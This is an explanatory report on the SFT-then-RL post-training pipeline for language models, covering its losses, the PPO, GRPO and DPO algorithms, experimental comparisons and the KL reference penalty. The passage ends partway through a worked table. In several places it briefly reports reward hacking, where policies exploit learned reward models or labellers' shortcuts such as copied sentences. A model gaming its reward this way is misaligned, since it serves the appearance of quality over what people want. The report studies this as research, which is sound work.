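# Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning in small and mid-sized language models

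## What is the two-stage pipeline, and where did it come from?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning (RL) is the usual way to turn a language model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train the network on a very large body of text to produce a base model. SFT then trains the base model to imitate responses that someone has written or selected as good examples. In RL, the model then generates its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

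Most small and mid-sized open models go through some version of this sequence. Here, "small and mid-sized" means roughly 0.1 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Several experiments that shaped the method used much larger models, which this report includes for comparison.

### One prompt through the pipeline

An example prompt is "An adult ticket costs £12 and a child's ticket costs half that. What do two adults and three children pay?" The answer is £42.

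A base model may well get this right, but it may also write four more ticket problems, since questions like this often appear in worksheets on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, includes a real example. When asked for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, produced a list of further writing assignments.

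For SFT, developers need the prompt and a good response to it, perhaps two lines of working that end in 42. At each position in the response, the model reads the prompt and the demonstrator's response so far, and training slightly raises the probability of the token the demonstrator wrote next. Training uses only the demonstration and ignores what the model would have written on its own. The network saved at the end is the SFT checkpoint.

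RL needs a prompt and a way to score responses, but no written-out response. The model being trained, usually called the policy, samples, say, eight responses. A short program checks the final number in each and finds the correct answer, 42, in two of them. The update makes the tokens of those two responses more likely and the tokens of the other six less likely, and the changed policy generates the next batch. Training also penalizes the policy for drifting away from a frozen copy of the model, usually the SFT checkpoint.

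If the prompt had been "Write a kind letter turning down a job applicant", no program could have graded the responses, so the score would have come from a second network that predicts which ones human judges would prefer.

### The SFT loss

A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the SFT objective in a form whose negative is the loss:

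$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim P_{\text{sft}}}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, q a prompt, and o the demonstrated response to it. 𝔼 is the average over the pairs of q and o in P_sft, the collection of demonstrations. The response has |o| tokens, where o_t is the token at position t and o_{<t} are the tokens before it. The term π_θ(o_t | q, o_{<t}) is the probability the model gives to the demonstrated token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens of the demonstration. If that probability is 1, the token adds nothing to the loss. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6, so the loss comes mostly from tokens to which the model gave low probability. Dividing by |o| gives long and short responses the same weight. Many training programs instead average over all the tokens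 in a batch, which gives longer responses more weight.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) criticized training on demonstrations alone because the loss doesn't account for how much a mistake matters, so it cannot treat an invented fact as worse than an unexpected synonym. A reward can penalize the invented fact more heavily.

### Reward models and verifiable rewards

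A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. It learns from comparisons, in which labellers see several responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried asking for absolute scores instead, but found that labellers could not make fine distinctions consistently. Developers typically start from the SFT checkpoint, give it a new final layer that produces a single number r, and minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all the comparisons. Here x is the prompt, y_w the response the labeller preferred, y_l the one the labeller rejected, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss treats the gap between two scores as the log odds that a labeller would prefer the first response, an assumption known as the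 Bradley–Terry model. The labellers' judgements are noisy. In Ouyang and colleagues' work, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training group with 69.6% accuracy. A policy that trains long enough against such a score can find responses that the reward model scores highly but people don't like, which researchers call reward hacking.

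A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program against tests, instead of from a learned judge. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a response earns a reward only if the check confirms it. They used mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a program can test. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, added a second reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning between the right tags. It used no reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking in large training runs. Verifiable rewards are limited to tasks with results that can be checked. There is no known answer for whether a rejection letter is kind, for example, and even where a known answer exists, a response can reach the right final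 number through wrong working.

Checks of this kind also supply the usual measures of success. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. Evaluators usually draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute

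$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all k-sized subsets of the samples that contain a correct answer. A model that finds 42 a quarter of the time has a pass@1 of 25% on the ticket problem and a pass@8 of about 90%. The two measures can come apart, though. A model that always solves one problem in four and never solves the rest also has a pass@1 of 25% on the whole set, and its pass@8 is still 25%.

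### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was first applied to simulated robots and video games. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to make several updates from each batch of samples without changing the policy too much. For every token, PPO needs an advantage A_t, which is how much better the outcome was than expected at that point. The expectation comes from a value model, another network trained alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come. PPO then maximises the average of min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t), where ρ_t is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that did the sampling. With ε at 0.2, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely than it was at sampling time, raising its probability further doesn't increase the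 objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the method scored 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty for moving away from the sampling policy. The drawback for language models is having to run the value model as well. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter value model with every policy, including the one with 1.3 billion parameters.

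Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the value model. The policy samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response i is its reward measured against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of all G rewards in the group. In the ticket example, two of the eight responses earn 1 and the others earn 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. In this basic form, every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The clipping is the same as in PPO. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt doesn't push the policy in either direction. According to the textbook *Reinforcement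 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO needs memory for one fewer full set of weights than PPO, because it holds the policy and the reference model but not the value model. However, GRPO usually takes many more samples per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither sampling during training nor a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of the RL stage, which is high reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference. The best possible policy for that aim has an exact formula in terms of the reward. Turned round, the formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy, as β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π_ref is the reference and β the weight of the penalty. That last term is very expensive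 to compute, but labellers compare two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

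This derivation is why DPO counts as a reward-optimising stage. Plain SFT on the preferred responses would treat each of them as correct and learn nothing from the rejected ones. DPO fits a reward to the comparisons, and the policy it produces is by construction optimal for that reward under the same drift penalty that PPO uses. However, DPO gets no feedback on new responses, because the pairs are fixed before training starts. As the policy changes, the pairs become increasingly off-policy, meaning that they come from an earlier version of the model or from some other source. DPO and PPO share an aim, but with a finite set of pairs they can produce different policies.

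*DeepSeekMath* describes all these methods in a single framework. Each method adjusts the log-probabilities of the tokens in a response and scales the adjustment by a weight. The methods differ in where the response comes from and what determines the weight.

| Method | Source of the responses | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | Always 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The SFT checkpoint | 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 |
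| DPO | Pairs, in the basic form from the SFT checkpoint | Positive for the preferred response, negative for the rejected one |
| PPO | The current policy | Advantage, using a value model |
| GRPO | The current policy, in groups | Advantage relative to the group, adjusted for drift |

*DeepSeekMath* tested several of these on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on correct answers worked better when the answers came from the current policy than when they came from the SFT checkpoint. The difference appeared late in training, when the policy had moved further from the checkpoint. GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely, performed better than both.

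### From 2019 to DeepSeek-R1

In 2019 the order of the stages was still an open question. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined the reward model, PPO and the drift penalty, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They found that 5,000 comparisons were enough to train the model to continue stories in a particular style. Labellers preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for a cheerful style and 86% for a vivid one. For summaries, the team tried RL directly on the base model and RL after SFT. RL after SFT scored best on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, but labellers preferred RL alone on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles.

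The preference for RL alone turned out to be suspect. The model trained that way copied 71% of its sentences in Reddit summaries and 98% in news summaries straight from the source, compared with 6% and 30% for the model trained with SFT and then RL. Copying does keep a summary accurate, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the RL-only model accurate, compared with 11 of 30 for SFT plus RL. But labellers also preferred the RL-only model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, and the researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copied sentences because that was quick. The earliest comparison of RL with and without SFT therefore favoured skipping SFT, but it relied on a reward that was not very trustworthy.

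Stiennon and colleagues settled on the now familiar order a year later. They started both the policy and the reward model from the SFT model, and measured the policy's drift from it. They also improved the labelling by collecting comparisons in large batches and staying in close touch with the labellers, who came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter RL model to the human-written ones in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times the size. Part of the RL models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, and correcting for length took about five points off their scores.

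InstructGPT extended the sequence from one task to nearly anything a customer might type. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO, and trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the smallest finished model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At 175 billion parameters, the RL-trained model also beat the SFT model in 73.4% of comparisons, but that figure doesn't measure the contribution of RL alone. Both models used the same base model and demonstrations, but the SFT model had gone through the demonstrations 16 times, whereas PPO started from a different checkpoint that had gone through them twice, with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in.

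RL also lowered scores on some standard language tests, a loss the team called an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they mixed further pretraining text into the PPO updates. The table shows the resulting gains and losses for the two smaller model sizes. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its figure is the percentage of answers that are both true and informative. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and their scores measure overlap with the correct answer, out of 100.

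| Test | Size | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 1.3B | 19.3 | 26.7 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 6B | 18.6 | 25.3 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| SQuADv2 | 1.3B | 58.9 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| SQuADv2 | 6B | 62.3 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 63.8 |
| DROP | 1.3B | 25.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| DROP | 6B | 30.1 | 31.0 | 27.1 | 29.4 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, the added text restored reading comprehension but removed nearly all the gain in truthfulness, while at 6 billion most of that gain remained. The SFT models had already lost a good deal of performance on SQuADv2, so RL did not cause all of the alignment tax. Both stages used little compute compared with pretraining. At the largest size, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

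Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI changed the second half of the sequence with Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and runs SFT, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards. The DPO preference pairs compare the SFT checkpoint's responses with those of other models, so they are partly on-policy. The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.1 on the team's test suite, against 62.9 for Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same base. The team released its data, code and a checkpoint from every stage at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so other researchers can test each stage separately.

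To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI took a very large base model, skipped SFT, and ran GRPO with rule-based rewards alone. The model's pass@1 on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within the same line of reasoning, and it did poorly at writing and general questions. The team therefore trained DeepSeek-R1 with two stages of SFT, each followed by RL. The first SFT stage used a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. The second mixed reasoning with ordinary writing tasks and used rejection sampling, which means generating many responses and keeping the good ones. The final round of RL combined rule-based rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The team used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer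 exposure led to reward hacking.

### Open recipes in 2026

Open recipes now combine these parts fairly freely, and developers may repeat or extend the two-stage pattern. SFT may lead into DPO and then one or more rounds of RL, with checkable tasks in one round and a reward model in another, or developers may run SFT again between two rounds of RL. Each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint. For RL on reasoning tasks, GRPO with a right-or-wrong check has become a common choice. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes this setup with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model. The penalty's weight may be zero, in which case the reference model has no effect on training.

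## Why train on demonstrations before optimising a reward?

The main reason to start with demonstrations is that a model can learn from them even if it couldn't have produced the answers itself. In SFT, each token of a written-out answer updates the model. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model can learn only from responses it happens to sample. If it never samples a right answer, every GRPO advantage is zero and the model doesn't change, however long training runs.

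### How often a group carries a signal

Suppose each response to a prompt is right with probability p, independently of the others, and GRPO samples eight. The group teaches something only if it contains both right and wrong answers, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - (1-p)^8 - p^8$$

| Success rate p | Groups with both right and wrong answers | Groups sampled per useful group |
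|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 125 |
| 1% | 7.7% | about 13 |
| 5% | 34% | about 3 |
| 30% | 94% | about 1 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, about 60% of batches of 64 prompts would contain no useful group, meaning one with both successes and failures. Larger groups don't solve this. With 64 samples per prompt, the share of useful groups rises to 6.2%, but each group requires eight times as many samples, and the policy still produces only about one success per thousand samples. A little SFT that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 1% gives RL nearly ten times as many useful groups for the same amount of sampling.

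Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run at the bottom of this table. The task was far beyond the model, and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. Verma's remedy was to start with an easier task and build up to harder ones. Like SFT, an easier starting task can raise the success rate, and so can partial credit for near misses.

The calculation also assumes that every prompt is equally hard, but difficulty varies in real training sets. An average success rate of 1% might mean that the model solves one prompt in fifty half the time and never solves the others. Only 2% of groups would then be mixed, always on the same few prompts. Uneven difficulty can also make a successful run look like a failure. Verma nearly stopped a 32-billion-parameter run on competition mathematics because 70% of its steps showed zero reward, yet the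 model was learning steadily from the rest.

### Format, language and answering at all

A response usually needs more than a correct answer to earn a reward. It must also put the answer where the scoring program can find it, and often be written in the right language. If a base model solves 30% of problems but uses the required tags only 1% of the time, and the two are independent, it earns a reward on 0.3% of its samples. With eight samples per group, only 2.4% of groups then contain both rewarded and unrewarded samples, compared with 94% if the model always used the tags. A few hundred demonstrations of the tags could close most of that gap without teaching the model any mathematics.

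How much this matters depends on how unfamiliar the format is. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trained models to build a small database while reasoning and then look facts up in it. RL straight from the base model failed, even with a dedicated prompt and rewards for correct format, because the model rarely produced valid structures and answered from memory instead. RL worked after a small amount of SFT. Early SFT checkpoints started RL with lower scores than later ones but finished at about the same level. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), on classifying hateful and propagandistic memes, likewise attributes the limited benefit of GRPO without SFT to the model having to learn the output structure and the task at once.

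By contrast, initial SFT made a search agent's training more reliable but had little effect on its final accuracy. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), runs without SFT sometimes collapsed partway through and began to produce garbled commands that the software couldn't execute, which never happened after SFT.

Checking only the final number also gives a base model little guidance about ordinary chat behaviour, such as tone, readability and when to stop. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept mixing two languages in its reasoning because its rewards did not favour using only one.

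### What imitation leaves undone

Demonstrations are efficient, but one long-standing reason not to stop there is that errors compound. SFT trains the model only on the demonstrator's text, but in use the model reads its own text, which may contain kinds of mistakes that appeared in no demonstration. Suppose that, until its first mistake, the model has a probability ε of getting each token wrong, and that in the worst case it gets every later token wrong too. The expected number of wrong tokens in a response of length T is then at most about εT²/2. With ε at 0.1% and 200 tokens, that is about 20 wrong tokens, compared with 0.2 if the model recovered immediately from each mistake. RL trains the model on its own text, so its updates take account of what happens after a mistake.

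Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that the compounding-error argument carries over to language models in its usual form. The argument requires a way to backtrack. A robot that drifts off the road can steer back, but a language model can only add tokens and cannot delete a wrong one. Models that write out their reasoning can backtrack in a sense, by noticing an error and correcting it a line later, so compounding error is probably a better argument for RL on long reasoning than on short answers.

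SFT also cannot mark a particular answer as wrong. In the ticket problem from the previous section, a model that charges the children full price gets £60. SFT makes the demonstrated solution more likely, and £60 becomes less likely only because probabilities must sum to one. Every other continuation loses probability in the same way, including correct rewordings of the solution. RL samples the £60 answer and lowers its probability directly.

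Finally, imitation training does not directly reward a model for doing better than its teacher. Developers can partly overcome this limit by sampling several answers from the teacher and keeping the best ones. Copying a much stronger model can even replace RL, but this requires having a stronger model to copy.

### When checking is easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues offer a more general explanation of why RL helps, starting from a puzzle about preference data. A reward model's scores contain no human judgement beyond what was in the comparisons it learned from, and some information is inevitably lost in training. Training the policy directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, should therefore work at least as well as RL with a reward model.

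They prove a version of this, in which both routes lead to the same policy if the reward models and the policies can represent exactly the same set of preferences and training finds the best solution in each case. They also prove that, in one simple version of the method, training a model to prefer each demonstration to one of its own samples gives exactly the SFT update on average. The model's own samples cancel out because raising the probability of every output in proportion to how often the model produces it changes nothing. Sampling from the policy therefore doesn't help by itself, and the benefit has to come from the scores.

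In practice the two approaches gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a series built for research, to summarise Reddit posts. Every run began from the same SFT checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't compare SFT with RL. One arm applied DPO to the human comparisons. The other had the policy write 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and applied DPO to the best and worst. Both arms used the same loss, hyperparameters and number of updates. GPT-4o judged the second arm's summaries better across three training seeds. A round of this online training, with no new human data, also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO.

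Further experiments tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the result, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. Both arms used the same penalty for drifting from the reference, so a difference in the penalty cannot fully explain the result. Online training still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from the SFT model's own samples, so the reward model didn't need unusually varied data.

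They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple judging rule from fewer examples, and RL then searches only among policies that do well by some simple rule, while direct training searches among all policies, which is harder with the same data. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one did no better.

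That evidence is suggestive, but noisy labels could produce the same pattern. If people disagree about a quarter of the comparisons, as they did in the early OpenAI work, reward models of every size may reach the same maximum accuracy. The argument also assumes that RL can find the policy with the highest reward. RL learns only from what the policy samples, and if all 25 summaries are poor, the best of them is a poor target, so the argument depends on a competent SFT checkpoint. It also depends on the simple rule being a good one. If the reward model has learned a bad rule, such as a preference for copied sentences, RL will find a policy that satisfies it just as efficiently.

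The case for RL looks clearest with verifiable rewards, which avoid the original puzzle. An answer key adds information that the model's own samples don't contain, and comparing a number with 42 is far easier than working out the ticket price. By the same reasoning, RL should have a smaller advantage for a long factual essay, where a judge may need as much knowledge as the writer.

### Training with and without SFT

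Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, compared models trained with SFT alone, RL alone, and SFT followed by RL. Dynamic programming is a method for making decisions over several periods, such as how much stock to order each week when demand is uncertain. The model reads a textbook problem in plain English, sets it up mathematically and writes code to solve it. Each version started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. SFT used 113,000 examples generated with GPT-4o. RL used about 8,100 problems, with a reward of 0.2 for code that ran and a further 0.8 for the correct numerical answer. The table gives the percentage of 132 test problems that each version solved at the first attempt.

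| Training | 90 easier problems | 42 harder problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| DPO only | 23.3 | 9.5 | 18.9 |
| GRPO only | 27.8 | 14.3 | 23.5 |
| SFT only | 40.0 | 21.4 | 34.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 48.9 | 21.4 | 40.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 66.7 | 40.5 | 58.3 |

GRPO added 19 solved problems when it started from the original model and 32 when it started from the SFT checkpoint. So besides its own gain, SFT made the RL stage more productive, which is consistent with the sparse-reward argument. But the design put RL alone at somewhat of a disadvantage, because nearly all the RL problems were ones that GPT-4o had failed at first. These are likely to be very difficult for a 7B model that hasn't been trained on the task, although the 0.2 reward for working code would have given it something to learn from. The original model had also already seen plenty of demonstrations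 during instruction tuning, so "GRPO only" here means RL without SFT on this task.

The study also gives some idea of how far the teacher limits the student. GPT-4o solved 38.6% of the test problems with a simple prompt, compared with 34.1% for the SFT-only model and 58.3% for the full pipeline. This comparison somewhat overstates the student's advantage, because GPT-4o did better with step-by-step prompting and retrieved examples, and the training data came from a similar retrieval-based method. In that setting, GPT-4o solved about 52% overall, calculated from its scores on the easier and harder problems. The student still finished ahead, but by only about eight problems. When Zhou and colleagues added data from a stronger teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, to both stages, the SFT-only score rose by about 10 points, but the final score after RL rose by only about 4.

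In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with and without SFT, starting from instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 in three sizes. They translated GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into Swahili with GPT-4.1 and kept about 2,300 of the better translations. The models had to reason in Swahili and put the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. A badly formatted response received no reward. Otherwise, the reward depended on whether the answer was correct and how similar the reasoning was to a Swahili reference solution. The test had 250 questions.

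| Model | Before training (%) | GRPO only (%) | SFT, then GRPO (%) | Difference from SFT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.8 | 51.2 | 57.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.8 | 53.6 | 65.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 2.0 |

Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the standard error of a difference is a little over 4 if the scores are independent. Only the 14B difference clearly exceeds that, and each figure comes from a single training run. The results do not show a clear trend of larger models needing SFT less. GRPO alone improved the 8B model more than the 14B one. The 32B model had the lowest score before training and gained the most from GRPO, perhaps because it could already do the mathematics and only had to learn the format. Lundin and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but did not test it.

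A shortage of successes is also unlikely to explain why SFT helped here. With success rates between 32% and 53%, more than 90% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures if the prompts were equally hard. The demonstrations probably supplied something else, such as practice at working through problems in Swahili. Earlier exposure to the language made an even larger difference. Lundin and colleagues ran the same two stages on AfriqueQwen-14B, a version of Qwen3 with further pretraining on African languages. It started well below Qwen3-14B, at 27.2%, and finished well above it, at 79.2%.

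### RL below half a billion parameters

Very small models have a reputation for falling apart under PPO. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, took five models with between 70 and 410 million parameters through SFT, reward modelling and PPO on three kinds of text: children's stories, news and Wikipedia articles. That made 15 combinations. They found three causes of failure:

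- **Frozen weights.** To save memory, they trained a small set of add-on weights, known as a LoRA adapter, instead of the whole network. Some versions of the standard software silently loaded the adapter as untrainable, so PPO ran normally and changed nothing. Merging the adapter into the model and attaching a new one solved this.
- **Rounding errors.** In a common 16-bit number format, rounding sent PPO's ratio of new to old token probabilities above a million in models with fewer than 200 million parameters. Switching to 32-bit numbers solved this.
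- **Collapse into incoherent text.** Extreme reward values could push the policy towards text that the SFT model would almost never write. They rescaled and capped the rewards, skipped batches with very large probability ratios, and restored the previous weights whenever an update produced invalid numbers.

Two of the three are faults in software and arithmetic, so at least part of the bad reputation has little to do with what small models can learn. With the fixes in place, all 15 runs finished, but the 70-million-parameter model gained nothing on any of the three kinds of text, even though it trained stably.

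Haque and colleagues argue that success depends on a fluent SFT model and a reward that scores good text above bad, rather than on the number of parameters. They measure fluency by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, and suggest a threshold of 20. Every gain in reward above 0.2 occurred below that threshold, but only three of the eight combinations below it improved by a statistically significant amount. Another three, all on news, did not improve at all. An inaccurate reward model for news could explain those three, but each reward model would have to be measured separately to check this. Without that measurement, any fluent model's failure to improve could be attributed to its reward.

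The claim about size is weaker still. Larger models within each family were also more fluent, and the three significant gains all came from the two largest models. On children's stories, a 135-million-parameter model and a 410-million-parameter one had nearly the same perplexity after SFT (7.0 and 6.5). The estimated chance that a PPO response would outscore an SFT response was 53% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger. These estimates come from the reward models used in PPO training, so they don't show that people would prefer the PPO responses. The threshold of 20 is best read as a warning that PPO is unlikely to help a model that can't yet write fluently.

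### Starting RL from the base model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero succeeded without SFT, which seems to contradict much of this. But its base model was already right 15.6% of the time on competition problems. At that rate, if the problems were equally hard, about 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain both right and wrong ones. It was also a very large model, and Zhou and colleagues caution that RL without SFT is often unstable and expensive, especially for smaller models.

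OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, provides evidence at 7 billion parameters. Its RL-Zero variants go straight from the base model to RL, while its Think model goes through SFT, DPO and RL. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested both on GSM8K. The base model got 56% right at the first attempt, the RL-Zero variants between 49% and 61%, and Think 93%. Think had already reached 92% after SFT on 2.3 million worked examples from stronger models. Some of the RL-Zero variants were trained on code or instruction following rather than mathematics, but none came close to the SFT result. All the models found a right answer within 16 attempts on at least 94% of problems, so the RL-Zero variants could solve most of the problems, but less reliably than Think.

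Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, report the best evidence for skipping SFT in a small model. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and tried RL alone, SFT alone and SFT followed by RL on checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL alone raised first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, it matched SFT followed by RL. RL alone also left scores on six general benchmarks essentially unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average.

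This result has limits. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed completely with some random seeds, and the reported scores leave those runs out. The main comparison used one solution per problem for SFT. When SFT used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT followed by RL had the best first-attempt accuracy. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, RL alone fell behind SFT. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the 1B model's pretraining increased the gains from RL, and RL alone then matched SFT. Pretraining a larger, 4-billion-parameter model did not increase the gains from RL.

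The base models in that last finding skipped the SFT stage, but they had already seen many worked answers before RL began. Bansal and colleagues' pretraining text was about 20% mathematics and included questions and answers from Stack Exchange. It also included FLAN, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions with answers, which is very close to SFT data. The OLMo 3 base model saw about 6 trillion tokens of general text and then 100 billion from a mix called Dolmino, the source of the extra 10 billion tokens that made RL work on MATH. A cleaner test of RL without demonstrations would remove instructions and worked answers from pretraining and then run the same RL. Bansal and colleagues instead varied the amount of mathematical text and the size of the model.

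The choice of first stage depends on what the base model can already do, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also suggests. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), considers SFT essential when the model is unfamiliar with the task or rarely produces a correct sample. Across Bansal and colleagues' checkpoints, the base model's pass@k predicted its score after RL well. Before choosing a route, developers can sample a few dozen answers per prompt and score them with the same format rules that RL will use. This takes little compute and shows whether RL would have any answers to reward.

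## What does the frozen reference checkpoint do?

The RL stage usually starts the policy from the SFT checkpoint and keeps a frozen copy of that checkpoint in memory as the reference. Training lowers the reward by a penalty based on how far the policy has moved from the reference. This penalty is separate from PPO's clipping, which compares the policy with the slightly older version that sampled the current batch.

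### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt x, the RL stage looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Here r is the reward, π_ref is the reference, and β is the KL coefficient. The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

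The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

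The table works this out for a prompt with only three possible responses.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Expected reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
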